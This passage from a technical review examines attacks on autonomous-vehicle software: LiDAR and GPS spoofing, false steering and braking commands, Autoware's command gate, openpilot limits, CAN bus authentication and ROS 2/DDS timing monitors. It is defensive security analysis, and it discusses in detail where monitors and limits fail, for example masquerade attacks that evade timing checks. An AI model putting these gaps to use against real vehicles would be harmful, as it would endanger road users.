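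A false object that gets past the detector may last for only one frame. Detectors make occasional errors, so trackers give little weight to an object that appears once. Suppose a planner reacts only to objects detected in three successive frames. If random faults produce a false object in 1% of frames, independently of each other, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. If interference succeeds in 96% of frames, the chance is 0.96³, or about 88%. The rule therefore filters out random errors much better than it stops a persistent attacker. It also delays the response to real objects. With a LiDAR that scans 10 times a second, waiting for two more scans takes 0.2 seconds, and a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time.

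Trackers also keep an object for a while after the detector loses it, so interference has to hide a real pedestrian for several frames in a row before the pedestrian disappears from the planner's input.

Ordinary engineering choices stop other errors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which objects placed around a parked car disturbed its detected position, so the software predicted that it would move and the self-driving car braked hard to let it pass. Apollo would probably not have made this mistake, because it smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. It also uses its neural predictor, the part that earlier studies had fooled, only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. A test that only connects a detector, a tracker and a predictor leaves out these features and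 can make an attack look more effective than it would be.

Whether an error causes danger also depends on the positions and speeds of the cars. A false prediction that another car will change lanes has no effect if the lane is far from the self-driving car's path, and a delayed detection leads to a collision only at certain relative speeds.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can stop errors from one of them. If a pedestrian disappears from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect them. Yet of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against a system with fusion. Many reported success rates therefore apply to cars with less protection than a typical design.

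Several of these obstacles disappear if the false data comes from a compromised node. Distance, weather and the difficulty of aiming a laser limit what an attacker can do to a sensor, but a compromised detector can report an object at any distance, in every frame. Only the filters downstream of that node can still stop the error.

### When fusion doesn't help

How well fusion works depends on how it combines the sensors. The poster *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving Systems against LiDAR Attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) tested a more recent version of Autoware in a simulator by removing the LiDAR points of a parked car, at the rates Sato and colleagues had measured on moving vehicles. The simulated car hit the parked one in all five runs with LiDAR alone, and in all five with each of two methods that added a camera.

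The camera detected the parked car, but this made no difference because in Autoware the camera can reject a LiDAR object but can't add one. Autoware groups the LiDAR points into clusters, projects each cluster onto the camera image, and counts it as an object only if it overlaps sufficiently with something the camera has detected. If the points are missing, there is no cluster to confirm. The other detectors in the test also needed LiDAR points. There were only five runs per setup, but the result follows from the design.

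Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false objects but makes the car miss more real ones. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each report a false object in 2% of cases and miss a real one in 2% of cases, independently. If both must agree, a false object gets through in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, but the car misses a real one in 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If one sensor is enough, the two figures swap. A designer could require agreement before hard braking but accept a single sensor's report for slowing gently, which would limit the harm from both errors.

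Localisation can fail in a similar way. Apollo combines satellite positions, LiDAR map matching and motion sensors in a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and corrects the prediction with each measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The gain K is larger when the prediction is uncertain and smaller when the measurement is uncertain. This normally protects the car well. For example, if a LiDAR position has a typical error of 0.1 metres and a satellite position has a typical error of 1 metre, a filter that weights each by the inverse square of its error gives the satellite position 1/101 of the total weight. A satellite position that is wrong by 5 metres then moves the combined estimate by about 5 centimetres.

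The protection works only while the filter accepts the LiDAR position. Filters commonly reject a measurement far from the current estimate because it is probably faulty. If false satellite positions have already pulled the estimate away from the truth, the filter can reject the correct LiDAR position. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study this "take-over" effect in *The Ghost Navigator*. Earlier analyses had attributed it mainly to sensor noise and update rates, but Zhang's team found that the vehicle's motion also matters. Their filter gave more weight to the satellite position as the car accelerated.

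Autoware has almost the opposite weakness, because it relies on matching the LiDAR scan to the map and uses satellite positioning mainly for a starting estimate. In simulations by Tanaka and colleagues, adding speed and motion data reduced the largest error from 23.9 metres to 7.1 metres in one city scene. On a rural road with little besides two poles for the LiDAR to match, the same data reduced it only from 8.70 metres to 8.66 metres. Autoware rejects a position when the scan fits the map too poorly, but without the motion data, errors exceeded 8 metres in all four scenes before this check stopped them. A large error could outlast the false data, because each match starts from the previous estimate.

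*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) points out that a second identical sensor helps against random failures but not against an attacker who knows how that type of sensor works. Sensors of different types are harder to fool at the same time, although fusion still works poorly when an attacker sends coordinated false signals to several of them.

### Fooled sensors and changed paths

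The tests at the highest speeds measured changes in the LiDAR data and in a detector's output, not how a self-driving car would react. Sato and colleagues fitted LiDARs to a car with no driving software in control and drove it towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, while a roadside device interfered with the LiDARs from up to 110 metres away. Speed had little effect on the results.

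These runs used two recent LiDARs, the Livox Horizon and the Hesai AT128. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a LiDAR recognise its own laser pulses and ignore others. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with and without interference.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, with interference | Horizon, without | AT128, with interference | AT128, without |
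| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

For the Horizon, the effect is clear at every distance. The AT128 figures are harder to interpret because its detector often missed the pedestrian even without interference. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without interference, so the 50% attack success rate that Sato and colleagues report is no evidence of an effect at that distance.

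They estimate that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The 522 milliseconds that He and Shi measured in Autoware from perception to decision would add 8.7 metres, so the car would have to recognise the pedestrian at about 29 metres. With the AT128, the interference removed nearly all the warning before that point. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector already performed poorly without interference, and the interference did not make it worse.

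Fingerprinting did make interference harder. In laboratory tests on the two fingerprinting LiDARs that Sato and colleagues examined most closely, the earlier technique removed at most 20% of the points. Their adapted technique removed 96% or more across an area large enough to hide a pedestrian. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to keep LiDARs on different cars from disturbing each other, not for security. A stronger version would need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes or reduce the LiDAR's range. Random pulse timing, another common feature of newer LiDARs, blocks the method that produced the false wall. Sato and colleagues could create the wall only on an older LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern. At 60 km/h, they added about 1,000 false points on average to that LiDAR's data when the car was 20 to 30 metres from the wall, but they did not test whether a planner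 would brake.

They consider it very likely that the crash and the sudden stop in their low-speed tests would also happen at high speed. The detection results make this plausible, but no driving software was in control at 60 km/h, so tracking, fusion and emergency braking could not intervene.

On recorded drives, satellite spoofing by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had success rates of 82% for leaving the road and 73.5% for entering the oncoming lane, against 59.5% and 45.5% for the method in *Drift with Devil* (Junjie Shen and colleagues, 2020). An attack counted as a success if it moved the position estimate sideways by 0.895 metres for the first outcome or 2.405 metres for the second. Because the drives were recorded, the figures don't include any correction that the controller or obstacle detection might have made.

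Zhang, Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested a small vehicle running Apollo, at 1 to 4 metres per second. It left its path and struck the kerb. For legal reasons they simulated the effect of false satellite signals instead of transmitting them, so the experiment can't show whether a real receiver would have accepted the signals. This limitation matters less for spoofed messages, because a compromised receiver driver could send false positions to the localisation software without any radio transmission.

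*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-world demonstration of LiDAR localisation spoofing on a robot travelling a long distance. Tanaka and colleagues, whose simulated car entered the opposing lane, say the next step is to test their own method in the real world.

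## What can a false steering, braking or throttle command do?

False sensor data has to pass through a detector, a tracker and a planner before it can move the car, and many errors disappear on the way. A false command enters after all three. If a spoofed message commands the car to steer left, the planner's data about a lorry in the left lane doesn't help, because the planner checks only its own trajectories for obstacles. In the laboratory, false commands made the QCar2 brake on a clear route in one trial and accelerate until it crashed in another.

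*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that filtering can reduce the effect of sensing errors, whereas malicious commands can cause a collision instantaneously. That slightly overstates how fast a car responds. Autoware assumes by default that the steering starts to respond 0.24 seconds after a command, then takes about another 0.27 seconds to complete 63% of the change. This lag gives a defence some time to act, but it also delays the effect of any correcting command.

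### Autoware's command gate

The gate node between the controller and the vehicle interface is the last software barrier in Autoware. According to Autoware Foundation's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, the node forwards commands from only one source at a time, such as the controller or the emergency handler. Its choice of source depends partly on a mode setting, which also arrives as a message, so operators need to restrict who may publish it.

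The gate then applies what its documentation calls a "final guard". This limits speed, acceleration, jerk, steering angle and steering rate, and the sideways acceleration and jerk that the steering would cause. It also limits how far the commanded steering angle can differ from the current one. A separate set of limits applies while the car switches into autonomous driving, when the old and new commands may differ sharply.

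Most of these limits vary with speed, for a reason that follows from the simple vehicle model Ishii uses. If v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles, the sideways acceleration is

a = v² tan δ / L

For a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, a steering angle of one degree produces a sideways acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared at 10 metres per second, but 5.6 at 30 metres per second. This calculation ignores tyre slip, so the second figure is only approximate. A steering limit that allows tight turns in a car park would give almost no protection on a motorway.

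The car's developers set all these limits, so the protection depends on the values they choose. They can't make every limit strict. In cars with ordinary pedals, for example, a strict jerk limit at low speed makes the car slow to start and lets it roll back on hills.

### Permitted commands can still be wrong

When a command exceeds a limit, the software usually replaces it with the nearest permitted value, which is known as clamping. For a limit of L in both directions, the rule is:

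output = min(max(command, −L), L)

If braking is clamped to a limit of 3 metres per second squared, a command to brake at 8 becomes a command to brake at 3. This is often enough after a brief software fault, because the controller sends a new command 0.03 seconds later. If the false commands continue, the car keeps braking as hard as the limit allows.

The gate also publishes a message when its filter is active. The Autoware Foundation treats activation during autonomous driving as unexpected and needing attention. The message is therefore a useful alarm for commands outside the limits, but a false command within the limits doesn't trigger it.

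A false command can be wrong for the situation even when its value is within the normal range. Braking at 3 metres per second squared is normal on the approach to a red light, but dangerous in fast, dense traffic. If a following car at the same speed brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later, it needs a gap equal to the distance it travels in those 1.5 seconds, which is 45 metres at 30 metres per second.

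A false command can also do harm by being too weak, and zero braking is within every limit. Suppose the car is 25 metres from a stop line, travelling at 10 metres per second, and should be braking at 2 metres per second squared. If false commands hold the braking at zero for one second, the car has 15 metres left and must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared. After 1.5 seconds it must brake at 5, and after 2 seconds at 10, which is about as hard as its tyres allow. The gate can't detect the missing braking because its limits don't account for the stop line.

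### How much time a limit buys

With steering, the time available is often shorter. If a false command pushes the car sideways with constant acceleration a, the car moves

d = ½at²

in time t. At 1 metre per second squared, that is half a metre after one second and 2 metres after two. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres of room on each side, so it reaches the line after about 1.3 seconds.

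The car keeps drifting after the false command ends. After two seconds of false steering, it is moving sideways at 2 metres per second. If it then steers back with the same acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it takes another two seconds and another 2 metres to stop the drift. The total displacement is at², or 4 metres, twice the displacement during the false command.

A limit on sideways acceleration is therefore safe only if the time before the correction takes effect is also bounded. If the car has m metres of room and the correction takes effect after T seconds, the limit a must satisfy a ≤ m/T². The table shows the result for 0.8 metres of room.

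| Time until the correction takes effect | Highest safe sideways acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.2 m/s² |
| 1 second | 0.8 m/s² |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.13 m/s² |

The last value is too low for normal driving. A car travelling at 30 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 900 metres needs v²/r = 1 metre per second squared to stay in its lane. Developers can't compensate for slow detection by tightening the limit, because the car could no longer follow the road. The steering delay also takes up 0.24 seconds in Autoware, so a total of half a second leaves 0.26 seconds to notice the false command and respond.

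### Limits in driver assistance

The best-documented actuator limits come from driver-assistance systems, where a human must watch the road. One is openpilot, open-source software from comma.ai that can steer, accelerate and brake more than 300 car models. Its safety code runs on a separate device, the panda, which connects the driving software to the CAN bus. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the panda passes on control messages only while cruise control is on, and must stop as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal. The panda also limits the commands themselves. These checks don't depend on the neural network that drives the car, so they still apply if the network's output is wrong.

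comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* states the aim of these limits, which is that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. At maximum steering, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. Constant acceleration would have to be about 2.5 metres per second squared to produce the same movement.

The limits follow international standards, including ISO 11270 for lane-keeping assistance. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems* lists that standard's example values as 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for sideways jerk. A car that starts out straight and steers as hard as these values allow moves 1 metre sideways in about 1.1 seconds.

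UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering equipment, and countries adopt it into their own law, as Australia did in the Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities' *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018). Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* cites the UN regulation for a lateral jerk limit of 0.5 g per second (4.9 metres per second cubed), almost the same as the ISO example. A proposed amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* shows that the regulation's tests of automatic steering also measure the force a driver needs to override the system.

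| System or rule | Acceleration and braking | Sideways movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| openpilot | At most 2 m/s² and 3.5 m/s² | 1 metre in 0.9 seconds at maximum steering |
| ISO 11270, example values | Also limits braking caused by lane keeping | 3 m/s², with jerk up to 5 m/s³ |
| UN Regulation No. 79, as cited | No figure cited | Jerk up to 4.9 m/s³ |
| Autoware's gate | Developers choose, by speed | Developers choose, by speed |

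A driverless car can't simply copy these values. According to comma.ai's safety model, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a driver-assistance system because the driver can take over, so the panda can block a bad command outright. A driverless car has no driver to take over, and it leaves the road if it stops steering in the middle of a bend.

The braking limit creates a similar problem. A car braking at 3.5 metres per second squared needs 89 metres to stop from 90 km/h, compared with 39 metres at 8 metres per second squared. A driver can brake harder than openpilot, but a driverless car has to make its own emergency stops. Its gate must therefore permit hard braking, so a false command can also make the car brake hard.

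### What simulations show about limits and drivers

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, tested false commands that stayed within the limits of openpilot 0.8.9, now an old version of the software. In 1,440 simulated runs, a car at 60 miles per hour approached a slower vehicle. The car got too close to that vehicle, stopped without reason or left its lane in 83.4% of the runs, and 44.5% of the runs ended in an accident. The software raised only four alerts, and its forward collision warning never came on.

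False steering led to a hazard after about 1.4 seconds on average, less than the simulated driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds. Unneeded braking took 2.8 seconds to do so and unwanted acceleration took 5 seconds, which should have left the driver time to act. Yet the driver prevented only one hazard across all 1,440 runs.

This last result probably reflects the driver model more than real drivers. The simulated driver reacted to alerts, to commands beyond the limits and to speeds more than 10% above the set speed, but not to what was visible through the windscreen. Many real drivers would notice that they had been closing in on the car ahead for five seconds. The simulation also left out automatic emergency braking. But it may have understated the danger of needless braking, because a sudden stop mainly endangers the traffic behind and the scenarios describe only traffic ahead. Almost all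 the braking runs were hazardous, but none ended in a collision.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a newer version of openpilot and a more realistic driver, who also reacted when the car followed too closely or came too near a lane line. They falsified the output of perception instead of the commands, so their results are only indirect evidence about false commands. Without any safety measures, every run ended in an accident.

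A limit check modelled on the panda's made little difference. With false distances to the car ahead, the driver alone prevented 40% of accidents, and the driver and the check together prevented 45%. With false road curvature, the driver alone prevented 48%, and the two together prevented 46%. The check probably had little to block, because openpilot responded to the false data with ordinary commands.

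When both inputs were false, adding the limit check lowered the share from 69% to 38%, which Chen and colleagues do not explain. With automatic emergency braking added as well, the share was 50% to 52%. They say it fell from 69% because the braking system overrode the driver, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the share was even lower with only the driver and the limit check.

They also varied the driver's reaction time, this time with no other safety measures. The table shows the share of accidents the driver prevented.

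| Reaction time | False distance | False curvature | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

Reaction time mattered most for false curvature, which affects steering. The decline is uneven, and each figure comes from about 120 runs, so differences of a few points may be chance. Even a driver who reacted within a second failed to prevent more than a fifth of these accidents.

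Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by false distances when it had its own trustworthy sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the same false data as openpilot. It prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature with either data source, because it can brake but not steer.

comma.ai has since changed the steering limits. Its release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* describe a redesign for cars that accept a steering angle as a command. The new code applies the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk at every speed. comma.ai introduced it along with support for two Tesla models, the Model 3 and the Model Y, and planned to extend it to Toyota, Ford and Nissan vehicles. This makes the limit more consistent, but the time available still depends on how quickly the driver reacts.

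### Commands on the CAN bus

A false command that enters on the CAN bus, below the gate, bypasses the gate's limits. *CAN Disabler* (2026) recounts three of the best-known demonstrations, all more than ten years old. Koscher and colleagues sent unauthorised messages from a control unit they had reprogrammed, Valasek and colleagues from an added device, and Miller and colleagues from a unit connected to the mobile phone network. According to Serag and colleagues, researchers doing this kind of work controlled the engine, brakes and steering, though they usually had to work out the car's proprietary message formats first.

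Defences have since become the larger field. Of the 107 defence papers in Serag and colleagues' survey, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages. *CAN Disabler* itself proposes a monitor built into the hardware of the CAN controller, the chip through which a control unit sends its messages. The monitor blocks messages that the unit is not authorised to send, even if malware has taken over the unit's software. But a compromised brake controller is authorised to send brake messages, and Serag and colleagues point out that a compromised unit can falsify the data it is supposed to send.

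Carmakers can authenticate messages with SecOC (Secure Onboard Communication), a standard from AUTOSAR, an industry partnership for vehicle software. In AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), the sender computes a short code from a secret key, the message's identifier, its data and a freshness value, such as a counter. The receiver checks this code as it would check the integrity tag on a ROS 2 message. The freshness value also lets the receiver reject an old message that someone has recorded and resent.

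A classic CAN frame holds at most 8 bytes of data, which leaves little room for the authentication code. SecOC lets the sender transmit only part of the code, and two of the standard's three predefined profiles use 24 bits. A single random guess then has about a one in 17 million (2²⁴) chance of succeeding. AUTOSAR cites guidance that 64 bits or more protect sufficiently against guessing, and leaves shorter codes to the judgement of a security expert. A receiver that counts failed checks would normally detect repeated guessing long before a guess was likely to succeed.

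According to the specification's introduction, authentication and integrity protection ensure that data "comes from the right ECU and has the correct value" (an ECU is a control unit). The value is correct only in the sense that it is the one the sender put in. If a false steering command reaches the vehicle interface over a ROS 2 topic, the interface translates it into a CAN message and SecOC adds a valid code, so the steering unit receives the false command in an authentic message.

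Even the first part doesn't always hold. SecOC mainly relies on a secret key that the sender and all receivers share. When several units hold the same key to check messages, each can also create valid ones. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) describes this weakness in two related standards. Its example is wheel speed, which the anti-lock brakes, the speedometer and perhaps the entertainment system all receive. A compromised entertainment system could therefore impersonate the wheel sensors and mislead the brakes.

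Digital signatures would solve this, because only the sender has the signing key. SecOC supports them, but the sender must transmit the whole signature, and Cena and colleagues consider signing every message too slow for the small processors in control units.

They propose a chain of one-time keys instead. The sender starts from a random final key and repeatedly applies a hash function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It then reveals the keys in the opposite order, one per message, so that each key satisfies

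K(j−1) = H(K(j))

The receiver hashes the new key and checks that the result matches the previous key. Other units can perform this check but can't work out the next key in time to use it. The scheme assumes that no device can hold messages back and release them later, which is reasonable on a simple shared bus. It would stop the entertainment system from impersonating the wheel sensors, but it would not stop a compromised wheel-sensor unit from reporting a false speed.

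## Why does it matter how often messages arrive?

The credentials in ROS 2 and the codes on the CAN bus control who may send a message, but not how often. Frequency matters because many subscribers in a driving system act only on the newest message. If two publishers share a topic, the one that sends more often has usually sent the newest message, so the subscriber may act mostly on that publisher's messages. Messages can also arrive late or not at all, and the car may then act on outdated information about the road.

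### The newest command wins

Autoware's controller sends a command every 0.03 seconds. The command topic has a queue of one message, so each new command replaces the one before it. This is a good design when publishers are honest, because it prevents a backlog of old commands. ROS's *Quality of Service settings* gives the ROS 2 default as a queue of 10. With that queue, a subscriber that fell behind could be working through commands 0.3 seconds old.

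The last command to arrive counts as the newest. In the words of the specification, "Only the latest command, not the latest time stamp command, is valid." A delayed command can therefore override one that the controller computed later. DDS follows the same rule by default when several publishers update the same data. DGIST's *DDS QoS Policy Guide* describes a setting that instead orders messages by when the publisher sent them, but that order depends on the publisher's timestamps.

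Normally only the gate node publishes on the command topic. If a second publisher sent commands at the same rate, it would send about half of the commands reaching the vehicle interface, and a higher rate would raise that share. The QCar2 trials, all at 60 Hz, did not test this effect.

A subscriber may not detect that two publishers are sending contradictory messages. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* gives typical rates of 50 Hz for position messages and 10 Hz for the planner's output. A planning node that runs on a 10 Hz timer and reads only the newest position skips four of every five position messages. The node therefore never compares the skipped positions with the one it reads, even if they disagree.

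### A monitor with only a lower limit

Autoware's specification requires an error report when the command rate is too low or too high. The monitor that currently watches the topic checks only for a rate that is too low. It warns below 5 Hz and reports an error below 1 Hz or after one second without a message. It can't report a rate that is too high because the underlying tool, Autoware's *topic_state_monitor*, has only five possible results: normal, not yet received, slow, very slow and timed out.

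The lower limits are also loose. At 5 Hz, commands arrive 0.2 seconds apart, more than six times the normal gap, and the monitor still gives no warning. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during one second without commands. The limits suit their stated purpose of detecting a controller that has stopped or become very slow. A separate rule requires the vehicle to make an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely for its current speed, but the specification gives no figure for this.

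ROS 2 already has a tool that can set both a lower and an upper limit on a topic's message rate. In an example from ROS's *Diagnostic Topic Monitor*, a topic that should run at about 25 Hz may vary between 23 and 26.5 Hz. Developers could set the limits for Autoware's command topic at, say, 30 and 36 Hz. A second publisher sending at the normal 33 Hz would double the rate to 66 Hz, far above the upper limit.

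The alarm also has to come quickly. In the earlier steering example, the car had only 0.26 seconds to notice a false command and respond. A monitor that averages over a full second would be too slow. One that counts messages over a quarter of a second would normally count about 8, or about 16 with the second publisher. An alarm set to go off at 12 would do so after roughly 0.18 seconds.

A shorter window makes false alarms more likely, because ordinary network delays can bunch several messages together. At 33 Hz, the car receives about 119,000 commands an hour. If the monitor wrongly reacted to one in 10,000, it would raise about 12 false alarms an hour, far too many if each one triggered an emergency stop. An upper limit on the message rate also fails to catch a few extra messages spread over a long time, because they hardly change the rate.

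Counting publishers is a more direct test than counting messages. ROS 2 can notify a subscriber whenever a matching publisher connects, which may be before that publisher has sent anything. The ROS monitoring tool rosgraph_monitor keeps a current list of the publishers on each topic and the node each belongs to. A second publisher is suspicious on a topic that should have only one, although a legitimate restart can briefly look similar. The test can't detect a node that an attacker has taken over, because that node is already connected.

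### Timing and ownership settings in DDS

DDS has several other settings that govern who may publish and when. ROS 2 exposes most of them, but not ownership. Developers who want a setting that ROS 2 lacks have to use the DDS product's own configuration file or programming interface (Burek, 2019, *ROS QoS*). This ties their software to that product.

| Tool | What it does | Available in ROS 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
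| One permitted publisher | Rejects publishers without permission for the topic | Yes, through SROS 2 |
| Exclusive ownership | Delivers messages only from the highest-ranked active publisher | No, only through the DDS product |
| Deadline | Reports a gap between messages that is too long | Yes |
| Liveliness | Reports a publisher that no longer signals that it is running | Yes |
| Message lifetime | Discards messages older than a set age | Yes |
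| Sequence counter | Numbers each publisher's messages | Yes, if the messaging layer supports it |
| Timestamps | Record when a message was sent and received | Yes |

Permitting only one publisher per topic is the strongest of these measures because it keeps a second publisher out instead of detecting it afterwards. But it doesn't help if an attacker has stolen the publisher's credential or if the topic needs several publishers.

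Exclusive ownership is meant for managing backups, not for security. Each publisher has a number called its strength. *Enum OwnershipQosPolicyKind*, from Fast DDS maker eProsima, defines the owner as the strongest active publisher. In the demonstration in eProsima's *Redundancy and Fault Tolerance*, a weaker publisher takes over when the main one stops, and loses its place when a stronger one appears. This works well for a controller with a standby copy. But publishers declare their own strength, so the setting protects the car only if none of them claims a higher strength than it should have.

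A deadline sets the longest acceptable gap between messages. With a deadline of 0.1 seconds on the command topic, a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 3 metres before the subscriber detected a silence, instead of 30 metres. But extra messages never break a deadline, and ROS 2 defines the subscriber's deadline for the whole topic, so a message from a second publisher can hide the silence of the first. Developers also have to set the deadline at both ends, because ROS 2 doesn't connect a subscriber that has a deadline to a publisher that has none.

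ROS 2 has two forms of liveliness. In the automatic form, the messaging layer sends the sign of life for the program, which reveals a crashed process but not a program that is still running and has stopped doing its job. The manual form catches more faults because the program has to publish a message or send the signal itself, but a compromised node can satisfy either form.

A message lifetime limit stops a subscriber from acting on old data. DDS calculates a message's age from the time of publication, so the age excludes any time a camera image spent waiting before then. The calculation also requires the publishing and subscribing computers to have well-synchronised clocks. ROS 2 discards expired messages without notifying the subscriber, so the subscriber needs another check to detect that messages are missing.

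Gaps in a publisher's sequence numbers reveal lost messages. According to ROS's *Struct rmw_message_info_s*, a publisher sends p₂ − p₁ − 1 messages between those numbered p₁ and p₂, so it sends three between messages 41 and 45. The diagnostic tool described in *ros2probe* (2026) measures message loss this way. A second publisher causes no gap in the first one's numbers because it has its own counter.

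ROS 2 also supplies an identifier for the publisher with each received message, so a subscriber can notice when messages come from two sources. This partly answers Deng and colleagues' complaint that ROS 2 messages carry no information about their publisher. A false message is still hard to trace, because the identifier is not the name on the certificate, and two programs may see different identifiers for the same publisher.

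The publisher sets the strength, counter and sending time of its own messages, so a dishonest publisher can choose values that look normal. The subscriber's side records when each message arrived and how many have arrived in total, so a security monitor should rely on these records first.

### What timing reveals on the CAN bus

The best evidence on timing checks comes from the CAN bus, where control units typically send each kind of message at a fixed rate. An attacker can add messages to the genuine ones, silence the genuine sender, or silence it and send false messages in its place. Researchers call the last a masquerade. *CANMentor* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary spoofing, in which the genuine messages may remain on the bus.

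In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five intrusion detectors on seven public datasets. They trained each detector only on normal traffic and broke down the results for three of the detectors by attack type. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks that the detector found. A perfect score is 100%.

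| What the detector uses | Flooding the bus | Extra messages with one identifier | Altered signals | Replayed messages | Silenced sender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message frequency, identifiers and statistics | 94.2 | 90.4 | 33.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Relations between messages, including their content | 86.1 | 65.2 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 13.5 |
| Order of the identifiers | 40.7 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 3.9 |

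The detector that uses message frequency did very well against flooding and targeted extra messages, but badly against the other attacks in the table. This fits the expectation that timing reveals added messages better than substituted ones. However, the results don't isolate the effect of timing, because none of the five detectors relied on timing alone.

The scores for a silenced sender look surprisingly low, since a simple timer can detect that a regular message has stopped. The scoring method may partly explain this. Koltai and colleagues counted a stretch of traffic as an attack if it contained at least one malicious message, and an attack that only removes messages may leave none to count. A deadline for each regular message is probably a better defence against this kind of failure than a learned detector.

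A masquerade defeats both kinds of timing check, because the number of messages stays the same and none is missing. Koltai and colleagues note that researchers often call such attacks "timing-opaque", and *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) describes them as particularly hard to detect. The defender must then examine the content of the messages or the electrical characteristics of the sender. Koltai and colleagues tested two detectors that examine decoded signals, such as speed. Both reached a balanced accuracy of about 91% on synthetic data, but only 59% to 76% on recordings from real cars, where guessing would give 50%.

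Researchers were slow to take up the harder problem of detecting masquerades. An older review that Koltai and colleagues cite found that 86% of 42 detection methods dealt with added messages and only 7% with masquerades. More recent work often covers masquerades, but in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared 53 detectors and found that most still concentrate on particular kinds of attack.

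Detectors that worked well on one car also did not reliably work well on another. The detector that uses message frequency had a balanced accuracy of 98% on recordings from a Hyundai but 57% on recordings from a Volvo. The one that uses the order of identifiers had 99.8% on the same Volvo data but 50%, no better than guessing, on data from a Kia. These datasets differ in their attacks as well as their cars. But one dataset contains identical attacks on two cars, and the detector that uses relations between messages had an F1 score of 30% on the Opel Astra and 89% on the Renault Clio.

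Koltai and colleagues deliberately did little tuning for each car, and their detectors had to learn what was normal from recordings. A carmaker could probably do better, because it can tune for its own cars and knows the intended rate of every message. Even so, it can't take a published detection rate as a forecast for its own vehicles. Koltai and colleagues recommend combining several simple detectors that cover different attacks.

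### Late and missing messages

Messages can be late without any change in their rate. If commands are sent every 30 milliseconds and each arrives 80 milliseconds late, they still arrive 30 milliseconds apart, and a rate monitor shows nothing unusual. But the car is responding to a situation that has already changed. At 30 metres per second, it travels 2.4 metres during the delay.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of about this size in *Abusing DDS Discovery*. DDS participants have to find each other through discovery messages before they can exchange data. On a drone-tracking system, excess discovery traffic raised the time from input to output from 60 milliseconds to more than 140. Xu and colleagues note that in a control loop running at 30 to 50 Hz, the extra delay can make commands arrive a full cycle late.

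SROS 2 keeps outsiders from causing this delay, but when the excess traffic came from a participant that had already joined, SROS 2 made the delay worse because its cryptography added to the processing load. In one comparison, the total delay was 193 milliseconds with SROS 2 and 63 without it. False message content did not contribute to the delay.

A similar overload can happen without an attacker. In *When Discovery Becomes a Storm*, Choi, Lee and Park (2026) modelled robots on a wireless network. When discovery messages are late or lost, the robots resend them, which crowds the channel and delays later messages further. The nodes inside a car usually communicate over wires or within one computer, so this failure matters more for fleets. Even so, engineers can't take a sudden delay as proof of an attack.

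A steady delay doesn't change how often messages arrive, so to detect it a monitor has to check the age of messages as well as their rate. ROS 2's topic monitor can do this for messages with a standard header. It flags messages that are older than expected and messages that seem too new, usually because two clocks are out of sync. The check relies on the sender's timestamp, so it can detect delay caused by an overloaded network but not delay hidden by a sender that falsifies its timestamps.

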